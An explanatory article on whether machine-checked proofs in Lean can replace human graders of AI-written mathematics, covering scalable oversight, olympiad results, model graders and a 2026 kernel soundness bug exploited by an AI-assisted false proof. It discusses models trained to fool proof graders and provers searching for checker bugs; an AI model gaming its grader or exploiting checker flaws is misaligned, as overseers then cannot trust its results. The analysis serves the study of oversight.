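# Do machine-checked proofs free mathematics from the limits of human graders?

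## What is the human grading bottleneck, and what does a proof assistant check?

A mathematical proof shows that a statement is true in every case it covers, by steps that follow from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose mixed with symbols, and other mathematicians read them to check whether they are correct. A proof assistant is software that does this checking. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code, and the software tests every step. The proof assistant that mathematicians and AI laboratories use most is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013.

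Proof assistants used to interest a small group of specialists. They matter more widely now because AI systems write proofs faster than people can read them, and some of those proofs are too long for anyone to read. If software can evaluate them instead, mathematics may be a field where human graders no longer limit the supervision of AI work. This depends on what the software checks and what mathematicians want from a grader.

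### Why grading limits mathematics

A natural-language proof, one written in ordinary mathematical prose, counts for little until someone competent has read it. For advanced work, only a handful of specialists may be able to do this, and they have their own research to do. This shortage predates AI. No researcher can verify every result that a new paper builds on, so mathematicians rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* calls this a "trust bottleneck".

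AI systems have made the grading bottleneck much worse. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at once, The Indian Express reported. Three came down the next day because a sign error in one had invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told the newspaper that such a release leaves researchers to check, without pay, text that may never have been meant for human readers.

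In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its model Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, or about 820 lines a minute. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day, without stopping to think, would need about 450 working days to finish.

Readers also make mistakes, and AI text can lead them to accept a wrong proof because it reads well. Weak mathematicians used to write mathematics badly too and stress the wrong things, so an experienced referee could often sense trouble from the prose. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that AI "has broken that signal" because its answers always look convincing, whether they are right or wrong.

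This matters for training as well as for publishing. If a developer trains a model to write proofs that earn high grades from people, a grader who passes a proof with a hidden gap rewards the gap. The model learns to write what graders pass, which matches valid proof only as far as the graders are reliable. A model grader, which is an AI model that judges proofs in place of a person, relieves the shortage of readers, but it can also be fooled. Training of this kind clearly rewards fooling the grader, and Tao's experience with AI systems is that "if you give them a goal, they will cheat like crazy", though how much damage this does in practice will vary with the graders and the problems.

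This difficulty is a case of what AI researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not do, or could not judge without help. A solution would have to keep working as the systems become more capable than their supervisors.

### What the referees of the Kepler proof could not certify

Mathematicians reached the limits of human grading well before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74% (π/√18) of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. According to Plus, a mathematics magazine, it consisted of 250 pages of conventional argument and over 3 gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve experts to review it.

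After four years the referees gave up. The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain of the proof but that the panel could not completely certify it. Robert MacPherson of the *Annals* had hoped that a full verification would build confidence in computer-assisted proofs, but he said they had failed.

*Proving the Kepler Conjecture* (Cambridge University Press, 2017) recounts that the referees carefully checked many parts of the proof and found no errors, but lacked the time and energy to check everything. The mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, who later described the review, attributed this to the nature of the proof, which "makes it hard for humans to check every step reliably". The full proof was published in 2006, nearly eight years after submission and still without complete certification.

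By then Hales had started to work around the referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof, which means writing it in the language of proof assistants. His team used two older systems, HOL Light and Isabelle, and finished in 2014. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) estimated that the project took 20 work-years and produced about half a million lines of code. A laptop can process the main part in about five hours, but one of the three computer calculations, a set of nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, takes about 5,000 processor-hours.

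The formal proof established that Kepler's conjecture is true, but it did not quite settle whether the 1998 proof was correct, because the team formalized a heavily revised version that divides space differently. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) state in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that they cannot vouch for the original text or code. Along the way, they corrected hundreds of small errors in a proof that a panel of twelve had reviewed for years, and one more serious error in its most technically demanding estimate.

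People still had something to check at the end, though far less. An auditor has to run the code, make sure that nobody slipped in an extra axiom, and ask whether the team formalized the right theorem. That last job means reading the formal statement, the code that says what the theorem claims, as distinct from the code that proves it. For Kepler it is short. Take balls of radius 1 and keep only their centres, a set V in which any two distinct points lie at least 2 apart. The claim is that for every such V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of points of V inside a sphere of radius r is at most

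πr³/√18 + cr².

A sphere of radius r has r³ times the volume of one ball, so dividing the count by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for balls that stick out at the edge of the container. It shrinks to zero as the container grows, leaving π/√18, the bound Kepler claimed. Anybody who can follow those few lines and trusts the definitions of π, distance and the rest can know what the team proved without reading the half million lines of proof. Hales and colleagues write that a proof assistant "largely cuts the mathematical referees out of the verification process".

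### How Lean works

Lean rests on a different logic from HOL Light but divides the labour in the same way. The basic distinction is between a statement and a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, illustrates it with a slightly botched version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed. Compiling a statement therefore establishes nothing about its truth, but nobody will get a proof of this one to compile.

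Proofs become checkable through an idea that logicians call propositions as types. Every expression in Lean has a type, much as in other programming languages; the number 3, for instance, has the type `Nat`, the natural numbers. Lean treats a proposition as a type too, and a proof of that proposition as an object of that type. The usual logical words then turn into familiar programming constructions:

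- A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q.
- A proof that something holds for every x is a function that takes any x and returns a proof for that x.
- A proof that some x has a property is a pair, made up of a particular x (the witness) and a proof that this x has the property.

To check a proof, a proof assistant only has to confirm that an expression has the expected type, which requires no insight into the mathematics. Ordinary compilers do a similar check when they reject code that adds a number to a piece of text.

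Most people build these proof objects piece by piece with commands called tactics instead of writing them by hand. The editor shows a goal and the available facts, and each tactic transforms the goal until nothing remains to prove. Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains that the tactic `rw`, for instance, uses a known equation to rewrite the goal, and closes the goal if both sides become identical. Other tactics run long automated searches. Working this way feels like playing a game, and Buzzard has told de Moura that Lean is his favourite computer game.

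Tactics produce a proof object, which Lean's kernel then checks from scratch. The kernel is a small part of Lean, and it alone decides whether a proof passes, so a bug in a tactic, or in an AI system that picks tactics, cannot get a bad proof accepted. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* (de Moura, 2026) gives a small example of a failed proof. Someone claims that 3 is odd, meaning that it equals 2k + 1 for some k, and offers k = 2 as the witness. That would require 3 to equal 5, so Lean rejects it. De Moura concludes that users need to trust only the kernel, not him or his automation.

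Lean users rarely start from bare logic, because new proofs can cite any definition or theorem in Mathlib, a shared library reviewed by human experts. In May 2026, De Moura counted more than 270,000 theorems in over 2.2 million lines, from more than 750 contributors. According to Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial portion of graduate material and selected research topics. A statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions is comparatively easy to trust, because other people have already examined and used them. Where Mathlib lacks a concept, whoever writes the statement has to define it first.

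A successful check may not mean that a theorem is fully proved, because Lean lets users write the placeholder `sorry` in place of a step they have not yet proved. Lean gives a warning but treats the step as proved. This is useful for planning a long proof, but a `sorry` that nobody notices leaves a gap in it. Lean's editor puts a double blue tick beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the theorem depends on an earlier one that contains a `sorry`.

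The remedy is a command, `#print axioms`, which lists every unproved assumption behind a theorem, however deep. An unfinished proof shows up there as an axiom named `sorryAx`. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a sound result should list no axioms beyond three standard ones:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a mathematician groups objects into classes by some relation, related objects land in the same class.
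- `Classical.choice`: from the bare knowledge that a collection is not empty, one may pick an element of it.

Working mathematicians use all three constantly, mostly without noticing. If any other name appears on the list, the proof also depends on that extra assumption.

### One theorem in code

The sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, that reads:

```lean
def even (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k

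theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : even a) (hb : even b) :
    even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is some k with n = 2k. The theorem's formal statement runs from its name to `even (a + b)`. It takes two numbers a and b, a proof `ha` that a is even, and a proof `hb` that b is even, and returns a proof that a + b is even. Everything after `:= by` is the proof.

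A proof that a is even is a pair, so the first `obtain` unpacks it into a number k and the fact `hk` that a = 2k. The second does the same for b, giving m with b = 2m. The last line gives k + m as the witness for a + b, so it remains to show that a + b = 2(k + m). The `rw` tactic replaces a with 2k and b with 2m, then applies `Nat.mul_add`, the library's distributive law, to turn 2(k + m) into 2k + 2m. Both sides now match, which completes the proof. If the witness were k × m instead, the two sides would not match and Lean would report an error.

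The kernel checks only two things about the object these tactics built. The object must be a function of the declared type, which takes any a, any b and proofs that both are even, and returns a proof that a + b is even. Each step must also use earlier theorems, here the distributive law, exactly as they are stated.

The kernel's check does not use much of what a human grader would consider. It attaches no meaning to the word `even`. If a careless author had written `n = k` instead of `n = 2 * k` in the definition, every number would count as "even", because every number equals itself. The theorem would still compile under the same name after a trivial change to the proof, and a hurried reader might not notice the error. Comments in the code, the text of any accompanying paper, and the author's identity also have no effect on the outcome. As Naskręcki (2026) notes in *Auto-formalization of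 mathematics with Lean*, the kernel certifies that the proof establishes the statement, but not that the statement expresses what was intended.

### Why this could end the bottleneck

Proof assistants appeal to people who supervise AI systems because a proof's acceptance does not depend on how clever or honest the prover is. Human grading gets harder as the author gets better, because a stronger author can write longer and stranger arguments and, if dishonest, hide flaws more skilfully. A kernel applies the same rules to a student's exercise and to the output of a system that no living mathematician could match. Under this design, which logicians call the de Bruijn criterion, a large, untrusted system may search for the proof by any method, so long as a small, trusted program rechecks the result. Naskręcki concludes that no hallucinated proof survives this check.

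Proof assistants also make length less of an obstacle. A longer proof takes more computing time, as the 5,000 processor-hours for Kepler show, but a laboratory can buy more, and a computer does not tire after years of checking. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, because a printed version would have been far too long for any person to check.

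Lean also changes the training signal. A developer can reward a model only when Lean accepts its proof, so the model gains nothing by covering a gap with elegant prose that might get past a tired or impressionable human grader. The work can run unattended, too. During the Fermat project, people at Anthropic occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics or Lean they wrote was the statement of the goal, which was one line that a person could read.

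If that arrangement applies generally, mathematics has a working solution to scalable oversight. This argument depends on four premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

1. The checker accepts only valid proofs. Everything above assumes that the kernel applies its rules correctly and that nobody can get around it. A soundness bug, a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of something false, would break the assumption, and a model in training has every incentive to find one.

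2. The formal statement says what was meant. This property goes by the name of faithfulness. Without it Lean delivers a perfectly good proof of some other claim, as with the careless definition of `even`. A person who reads the statement can catch the mistake, provided that the statement is short enough to read and the reader knows both the mathematics and Lean.

3. Results arrive in formal form at bearable cost. A kernel can do nothing with a natural-language proof. At Flyspeck's price of 20 work-years, formalization would remain a luxury for a few famous theorems, and nearly all new mathematics would still go to human readers. The hope lies in autoformalization, in which an AI system does the translating, and the 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem are the best-known sign that the price has dropped.

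4. Correctness is what the grader had to judge. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, a former editor of the journal *Experimental Mathematics*, told the Simons Foundation that a journal asks two separate questions about a paper: whether the mathematics is correct and whether it is interesting. Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, he pointed out, and nobody would publish that. If graders spent much of their effort on whether a result was worth having, or on whether anyone could learn something from the proof, then a machine that settles correctness leaves that part of their work where it was.

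## Has machine checking replaced human graders at the level of the mathematical olympiad?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students that began in 1959. Contestants solve three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours, and every solution earns up to 7 points, for a maximum of 42. Because the answers are proofs, human markers called coordinators have to read them. The coordinators use confidential marking schemes and consult the team leaders and one another to keep the marks consistent.

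AI systems have reached medal standard by two routes. On the formal route, someone translates the problem into Lean, the system writes a Lean proof, and Lean's kernel accepts or rejects it. On the natural-language route, the system reads the same text as the students and writes a proof in ordinary prose, which people or AI models then grade. The formal route reached medal standard first, in 2024. Since then, machine checking has replaced people in training some systems, but the results that made the news in 2025 and 2026 mostly depended on people or other AI models reading prose.

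### AlphaProof and the kernel as a training reward

In July 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, working together, had become the first AI systems to reach the standard of a silver medallist. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes how AlphaProof learned to write Lean.

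AlphaProof's design comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A position is an unfinished Lean proof, and a move is a tactic. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and a search program tries the promising sequences in Lean. Each tactic subtracts one point from the score, so shorter proofs score better. When a tactic splits the goal into several parts, only the part with the longest proof counts toward the score, which rewards even splits.

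A theorem prover needs millions of problems to train on, and people had formalized far too few. DeepMind therefore trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about 1 million natural-language problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, choosing between the two at random. Lean checked the attempts, which were too many for any team of people to mark, and the network learned only from the proofs and disproofs that passed. This training took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), or 4,000 chips running for 20 days, and the translation took about another 100,000 TPU days.

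Many of the 80 million translations were wrong, but Hubert and colleagues kept them because AlphaProof could still practise on them, by proving a mistranslated problem if it was true or disproving it if the mistake had made it false. Faithfulness, the second premise, therefore hardly matters while a system is learning to prove things, but it becomes important when somebody wants to know whether the system has solved a particular problem.

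During training, DeepMind's software worked on one part of a proof at a time by temporarily closing the other parts with a private placeholder axiom. A proof that relied on that axiom would be invalid, so DeepMind reran every finished proof from the beginning through the standard Lean program and checked that it used only Lean's three usual axioms.

### What people did for AlphaProof at the 2024 olympiad

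DeepMind froze the system before the contest and arranged for the mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers to mark its solutions under the official rules. After the problems were released, experts translated the five non-geometry ones into Lean by hand. The judges had agreed to this because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve a problem once it was stated formally.

The experts' attempts at the fifth problem failed throughout the first day. In the problem, Turbo the snail must cross a board with hidden monsters and wants a strategy that guarantees success within as few attempts as possible. A teenager can picture this immediately, but stating it in Lean requires defining the board, a legal path, what the snail learns from a failed attempt, and a strategy that depends on everything learned so far.

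AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the year, which only five students solved. Each took two to three days. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could prove the original. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, so together they scored 28 points, one short of gold.

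Lean's kernel accepted all three of AlphaProof's proofs, and Gowers and Myers then gave each proof full marks. The agreement is reassuring, but three proofs are a tiny sample, and the judges saw only proofs that Lean had already accepted.

### Why olympiad problems suit Lean, and where they do not

Most olympiad problems take a few lines to state and use ideas that Mathlib already contains. The first problem of 2024 asks for every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. With α = 2, for instance, the sum is n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n, while α = 1 already fails at n = 2, where the sum is 3. In Lean, the question and its answer can look like this:

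```lean
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →
      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊(i : ℝ) * α⌋} =
    {α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}
```

The first set contains the numbers with the required property, and the second contains the even integers. The symbol `∣` means "divides", and `Finset.Icc 1 n` is the set of whole numbers from 1 to n. Real numbers, rounding, sums, divisibility and evenness all have standard definitions in Mathlib. Someone who knows a little Lean can compare these lines with the English in a couple of minutes.

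The example also shows a problem with "find all" questions. A solver could replace the second set with a copy of the first. Lean would accept the proof because the two sides are identical, but the solver would not have answered the question. Everyone at an olympiad understands that "find all" means "describe them simply", but the kernel has no rule requiring a simple description.

At the 2024 contest, the experts left the answer blank, and another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, proposed 500 candidates for each such problem, always including the right one. AlphaProof then tried to disprove the wrong ones, searching for ten minutes on each. It eliminated 99% of them for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth.

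The experts could not sensibly state many of the geometry questions in Lean, because Mathlib then lacked usable versions of several school concepts, such as the incircle of a triangle. Combinatorics questions can be stated in Lean, but often with great effort, and their proofs are laborious too. A proof may have to spell out, case by case, a construction that a reader would understand from a drawing.

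Hubert and colleagues report success rates that vary widely by subject. On 258 past IMO problems that experts had formalized, none of them in geometry, AlphaProof's heaviest setting solved 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but 20.3% in combinatorics. DeepMind's translation model also struggled with combinatorics. It correctly translated 60% of 50 representative IMO problems on its first try, including 81.3% of those in algebra but 33.3% of those in combinatorics. At the contest itself, it correctly translated the same three problems that AlphaProof went on to solve, so the experts' formalizations of those three turned out to be unnecessary.

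Later systems do the translation themselves. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), researchers give AxiomProver, a system from the startup Axiom Math, a problem in plain language, and it translates the problem into Lean and then proves it. Experts no longer have to do the translation, but somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

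### Who graded the results of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Google dropped the translation step. It used a general-purpose model, Gemini Deep Think, which according to The Express Tribune worked entirely in natural language and finished within the contest's time limit. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. Some smaller competitors kept using Lean.

| Year | System | Reported result | Who graded |
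|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google, Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 | IMO coordinators; the IMO president confirmed the score |
| 2025 | OpenAI, experimental model | 35 of 42 | Former olympiad medallists; OpenAI did not enter |
| 2025 | Harmonic | 5 of 6 problems | Lean |
| 2025 | ByteDance | 4 of 6 problems | Lean |
| 2026 | Huawei, Celia | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers, by the companies' account |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu, dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers, by the companies' account |
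| 2026 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 of 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |

Google's 2025 score has the clearest backing. Dawn (2025) reported that the IMO president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points and said the graders had found most of the solutions easy to follow, although his statement reached the press through Google. Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying that IMO coordinators and experts had "officially graded and certified" the results.

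OpenAI's score had no such backing. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) explains that the company tried the problems without entering the contest, and MWN Lifestyle reported that former olympiad medallists had reviewed the proofs. Both companies published their solutions, however, so outsiders could examine them.

Official grading may also have been less formal than it sounds. The online post *a brief perspective from an imo coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops and asking coordinators to judge solutions on the spot, without the marking schemes, team leaders and discussion among colleagues that normal marking involves. The post does not name the companies, so it is unclear how far its account applies to Google's result. A commenter who had read Google's and OpenAI's answers to three of the problems thought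 they would all earn full marks, though OpenAI's answer to the fourth problem went in circles a lot.

I think the proofs were probably right.

Nobody outside the companies could confirm how the models had produced their proofs. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, quotes Dolinar as saying that the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computing, or whether any human had been involved. Lean would not have helped, since its kernel accepts a valid proof regardless of who wrote it.

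Lean does help with correctness. Harmonic posted its five formal proofs, so anyone with a computer could recheck them without a coordinator. Riehl prefers formal proofs for that reason, and writes that she will never trust a language model for a proof she cannot verify herself. But she also notes that in 2025 the problems had to be specially written for the formal systems, which still needed days to solve them.

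The time gap soon narrowed. In December 2025 AxiomProver attempted the Putnam, an undergraduate contest with twelve problems. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved all twelve in Lean, eight within the exam time. Axiom released the proofs, so others can check them, but they must take the company's word for the timing.

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 students achieved. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits the first to Xiaohongshu, which runs the social media app RedNote, and Huawei announced the other. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had to answer within a time limit, and sent their solutions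 to the organisers for grading. These details come from Xiaohongshu, and a public statement from the organisers would make them firmer.

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, obtained four more perfect scores by giving the problems to four leading models himself. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that much of the press treated these scores as equal to the other two, although the graders were AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude. One of the four models also came from Anthropic. Here AI agents replaced the human graders, but the agents read the proofs rather than checking them with a kernel.

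### How accurately models grade prose

In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such graders agree with experts. They collected proofs that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote for 350 olympiad-style problems in algebra and number theory. Experts decided whether each proof was correct and, if not, marked the first wrong step. Six models then attempted the same task in one pass.

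The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, gave the right verdict on 89.1% of the proofs, and GPT-5.4 on 88.3%. The weakest, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, was right on 71.1%. The task was harder when the models also had to name the first wrong step, and the best at it, GPT-5.4, was right 72.3% of the time.

If a model grader misjudged one proof in nine on Das's test and its errors were independent, it would judge all six solutions correctly only about half the time. Newer graders may well do better, and clean solutions from strong models may be easier to grade than GPT-4o's. Still, a perfect score from a model grader is weaker evidence than one from a kernel or a panel of coordinators.

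FaithSieve itself is an attempt to improve on this by giving the grader some help from Lean. The obvious approach, asking Lean to prove the theorem, would not work. Suppose a student argues from a to b and then from b to c, and the first step is wrong. A strong prover may find its own way from a to c, which shows that the theorem is true but leaves the student's mistake undetected. FaithSieve therefore works on small pieces:

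1. A model breaks the proof into small steps and records what the proof assumes and still has to show at each point.
2. It scores each step for suspicion, and picks the earliest suspicious one along with a few steps before it.
3. It writes down what each chosen step has to establish. For a split into cases, for example, this could be that the cases cover every possibility.
4. It translates that claim into Lean and scores the translation for faithfulness. If the score is too low, it revises the translation, and if that fails too, it sets the Lean evidence aside.
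5. A prover then looks for a Lean proof of the claim, or of its negation if the step looks wrong. Running out of time counts as inconclusive.

Simple numerical claims go to an ordinary calculator program instead of Lean. Finally, a model combines the evidence into a verdict on the whole proof.

The faithfulness score in the fourth step is

S = √(P × C) × H,

where P measures how well the translation keeps the assumptions, C how well it keeps the conclusion, and H its overall meaning, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A translation that keeps the conclusion perfectly but only half of the assumptions can score at most √0.5, or about 0.71. Multiplying the terms means that a good conclusion cannot fully make up for missing assumptions. The scores themselves come from a model, however, so this part of the system is still a model grader.

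Wang and colleagues tested the full system and versions with parts removed, using GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the percentage of the 350 proofs on which each got the verdict right, and in brackets the percentage on which it also located any first error:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 88.3 (72.3) | 76.0 (53.7) |
| Full FaithSieve | 93.7 (81.4) | 89.1 (74.0) |
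| Without the faithfulness threshold | 86.3 (70.9) | 86.0 (70.9) |
| Without the division into small steps | 72.3 (60.9) | 77.7 (62.3) |

The full system cut GPT-5.4's wrong verdicts from 41 to 22. The small model improved even more and ended slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 working alone. Results on 200 university-level proofs were similar. GPT-5.4 rose from 87.0% to 92.5%, though it did not improve in convex optimization.

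When Wang and colleagues relaxed the faithfulness threshold (third row), GPT-5.4 with Lean did no better than GPT-5.4 without it, and slightly worse on these figures. A Lean proof of the wrong claim can mislead a grader into changing a correct judgement.

These results probably overstate how well model graders would work as a training signal. GPT-4o was not being trained to get proofs past the grader, and a model that was would learn to exploit the grader's tendency to pass some bad proofs. The verdict figures count those errors together with good proofs that the grader failed. The olympiad set also has no geometry or combinatorics.

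### Which premises hold almost for free

Two of the four premises are easy to accept at this level. An olympiad grader mostly has to judge correctness, because a committee has already chosen the problems and nobody asks whether the result is interesting. The main thing lost with machine checking is partial credit, since the kernel cannot give 3 points out of 7 for a good idea. The soundness of the checker is also only a minor worry, because the proofs are short enough for experts to read if anything looks suspicious.

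Translating a problem faithfully into Lean is easy in algebra and number theory, where the statements are short and use familiar definitions. It is harder in combinatorics, as with the problem about Turbo the snail, and in 2024 much of geometry was out of reach. Even simple problems are sometimes mistranslated. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F, a widely used set of school-level competition problems in Lean, because some of its statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions. Lean can prove anything from contradictory assumptions, so a system could "solve" those problems without doing any mathematics. But an olympiad has only six problems a year, and one careful translation of each will serve every competitor.

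The remaining premise, that results arrive in formal form, holds only for systems built to write Lean. Google and OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model can reach gold-medal standard without using Lean. This was practical because human graders can mark a few short solutions without much work. They have the official marking schemes and usually know what a correct answer looks like.

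## Can the checker be trusted when an AI writes the proof?

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted because of a soundness bug. The disproof contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The conjecture concerns a simple procedure: take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Mathematicians have neither proved it nor found an exception, and Kumar's disproof doesn't change that because it depends on the bug.

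### How a false proof passed two checkers

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wrote an account of the incident, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's work to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a proposition that should have no proof, and reported it. Anyone with such a proof can make Lean prove any statement, including that the Collatz conjecture is true, that it is false, and that 1 equals 2. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report.

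The fault was in how the kernel handled inductive types, which a user defines by listing the ways to build their members. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. These definitions can be nested, as when a tree consists of a node and a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites nested definitions in a simpler form, and in unusual cases it dropped part of a definition without checking it. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the front end, the part of Lean that reads a user's code, catches the error first. Triggering it took a program that passed the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura describes the bug as a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

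Kumar's false proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. Nanoda should have caught it, because it checks the expression that Lean's kernel never inspected, but an unrelated bug made the old version wrongly accept that expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported the one in Lean.

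Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

Lean's developers acknowledged in the release notes for the corrected version (2026) that the bug could also mislead people who used Comparator, the tool Lean's users rely on to check untrusted proofs. They advised anyone who might face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Lean's later notes, dated August 10, 2026, list twelve changes to the kernel and related code. Five fix soundness bugs, including the one from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of those five bugs could mislead a Comparator user who ran no external checker.

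Most mathematicians expect the Collatz conjecture to be true, so they would be suspicious of a disproof. They would be less suspicious of a false proof of something that everybody already believed.

### What belongs in a kernel

Other proof assistants have the same problem. Rocq, an older system formerly called Coq, also has a kernel, and a search with Claude's help found seven bugs in it. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few bugs affecting Lean's soundness in earlier years. In 2026 there was a short spike in such bugs in Lean's kernel, the independent checkers and other proof assistants.

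One remedy is to put less in the kernel. Lawrence Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created Isabelle, has long argued that a kernel should contain the basic rules of its logic and very little else. Isabelle's usual logic has no built-in rule for inductive types. When a user defines one, a separate program constructs it from simpler ingredients and proves that it behaves as expected, and the kernel checks those proofs. A bug in that program normally leads to an error message. Lean's kernel handles inductive types directly, including nested ones, so a similar bug can make it accept a false theorem. The July bug was in the bookkeeping for nested types, which fits Paulson's argument well.

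The argument for Lean's approach is largely practical. Lean's kernel calculates with inductive types constantly, and deriving everything from simpler rules takes extra work. On July 30, Breitner asked Claude to help him build a checker that would justify each of its steps in a small system based on set theory. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra justifications made it too slow for practical use, and he abandoned it.

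Breitner did extract a useful tool from the experiment. It constructs any inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones, and proves that the construction behaves as it should. This approach is close to what Paulson recommends, although the tool runs outside Lean's kernel. Lean's developers are also simplifying its logic to make checkers easier to write.

### Why several checkers help, and when they do not

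The usual defence is to export a finished proof and run it through several independent checkers. The Hindustan Times explains that people have written versions of Lean's kernel in different programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can help. Suppose that an honest author makes a mistake, and that the chance of a particular checker missing it is 1 in 1,000. If a second checker is equally good and its bugs are unrelated to those of the first, the chance that both miss it is

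1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

A third such checker reduces the chance to one in a billion.

This multiplication works only if the bugs really are unrelated. Lean4Lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, had the July bug too, because he had adapted its handling of inductive types from Lean's own kernel. Suppose that the two checkers share a tenth of their bugs, so that a mistake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a shared one. The chance that both miss it is then about

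1/10,000 + (9/10,000)² ≈ 1/9,900,

which is about a hundred times worse than one in a million. The shared bugs account for nearly all of the risk, and better performance on the rest would hardly change the result.

A prover that searches for bugs is a different matter again, because it can keep trying. If each attempt has a one in a million chance of fooling both checkers, then a million independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

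1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

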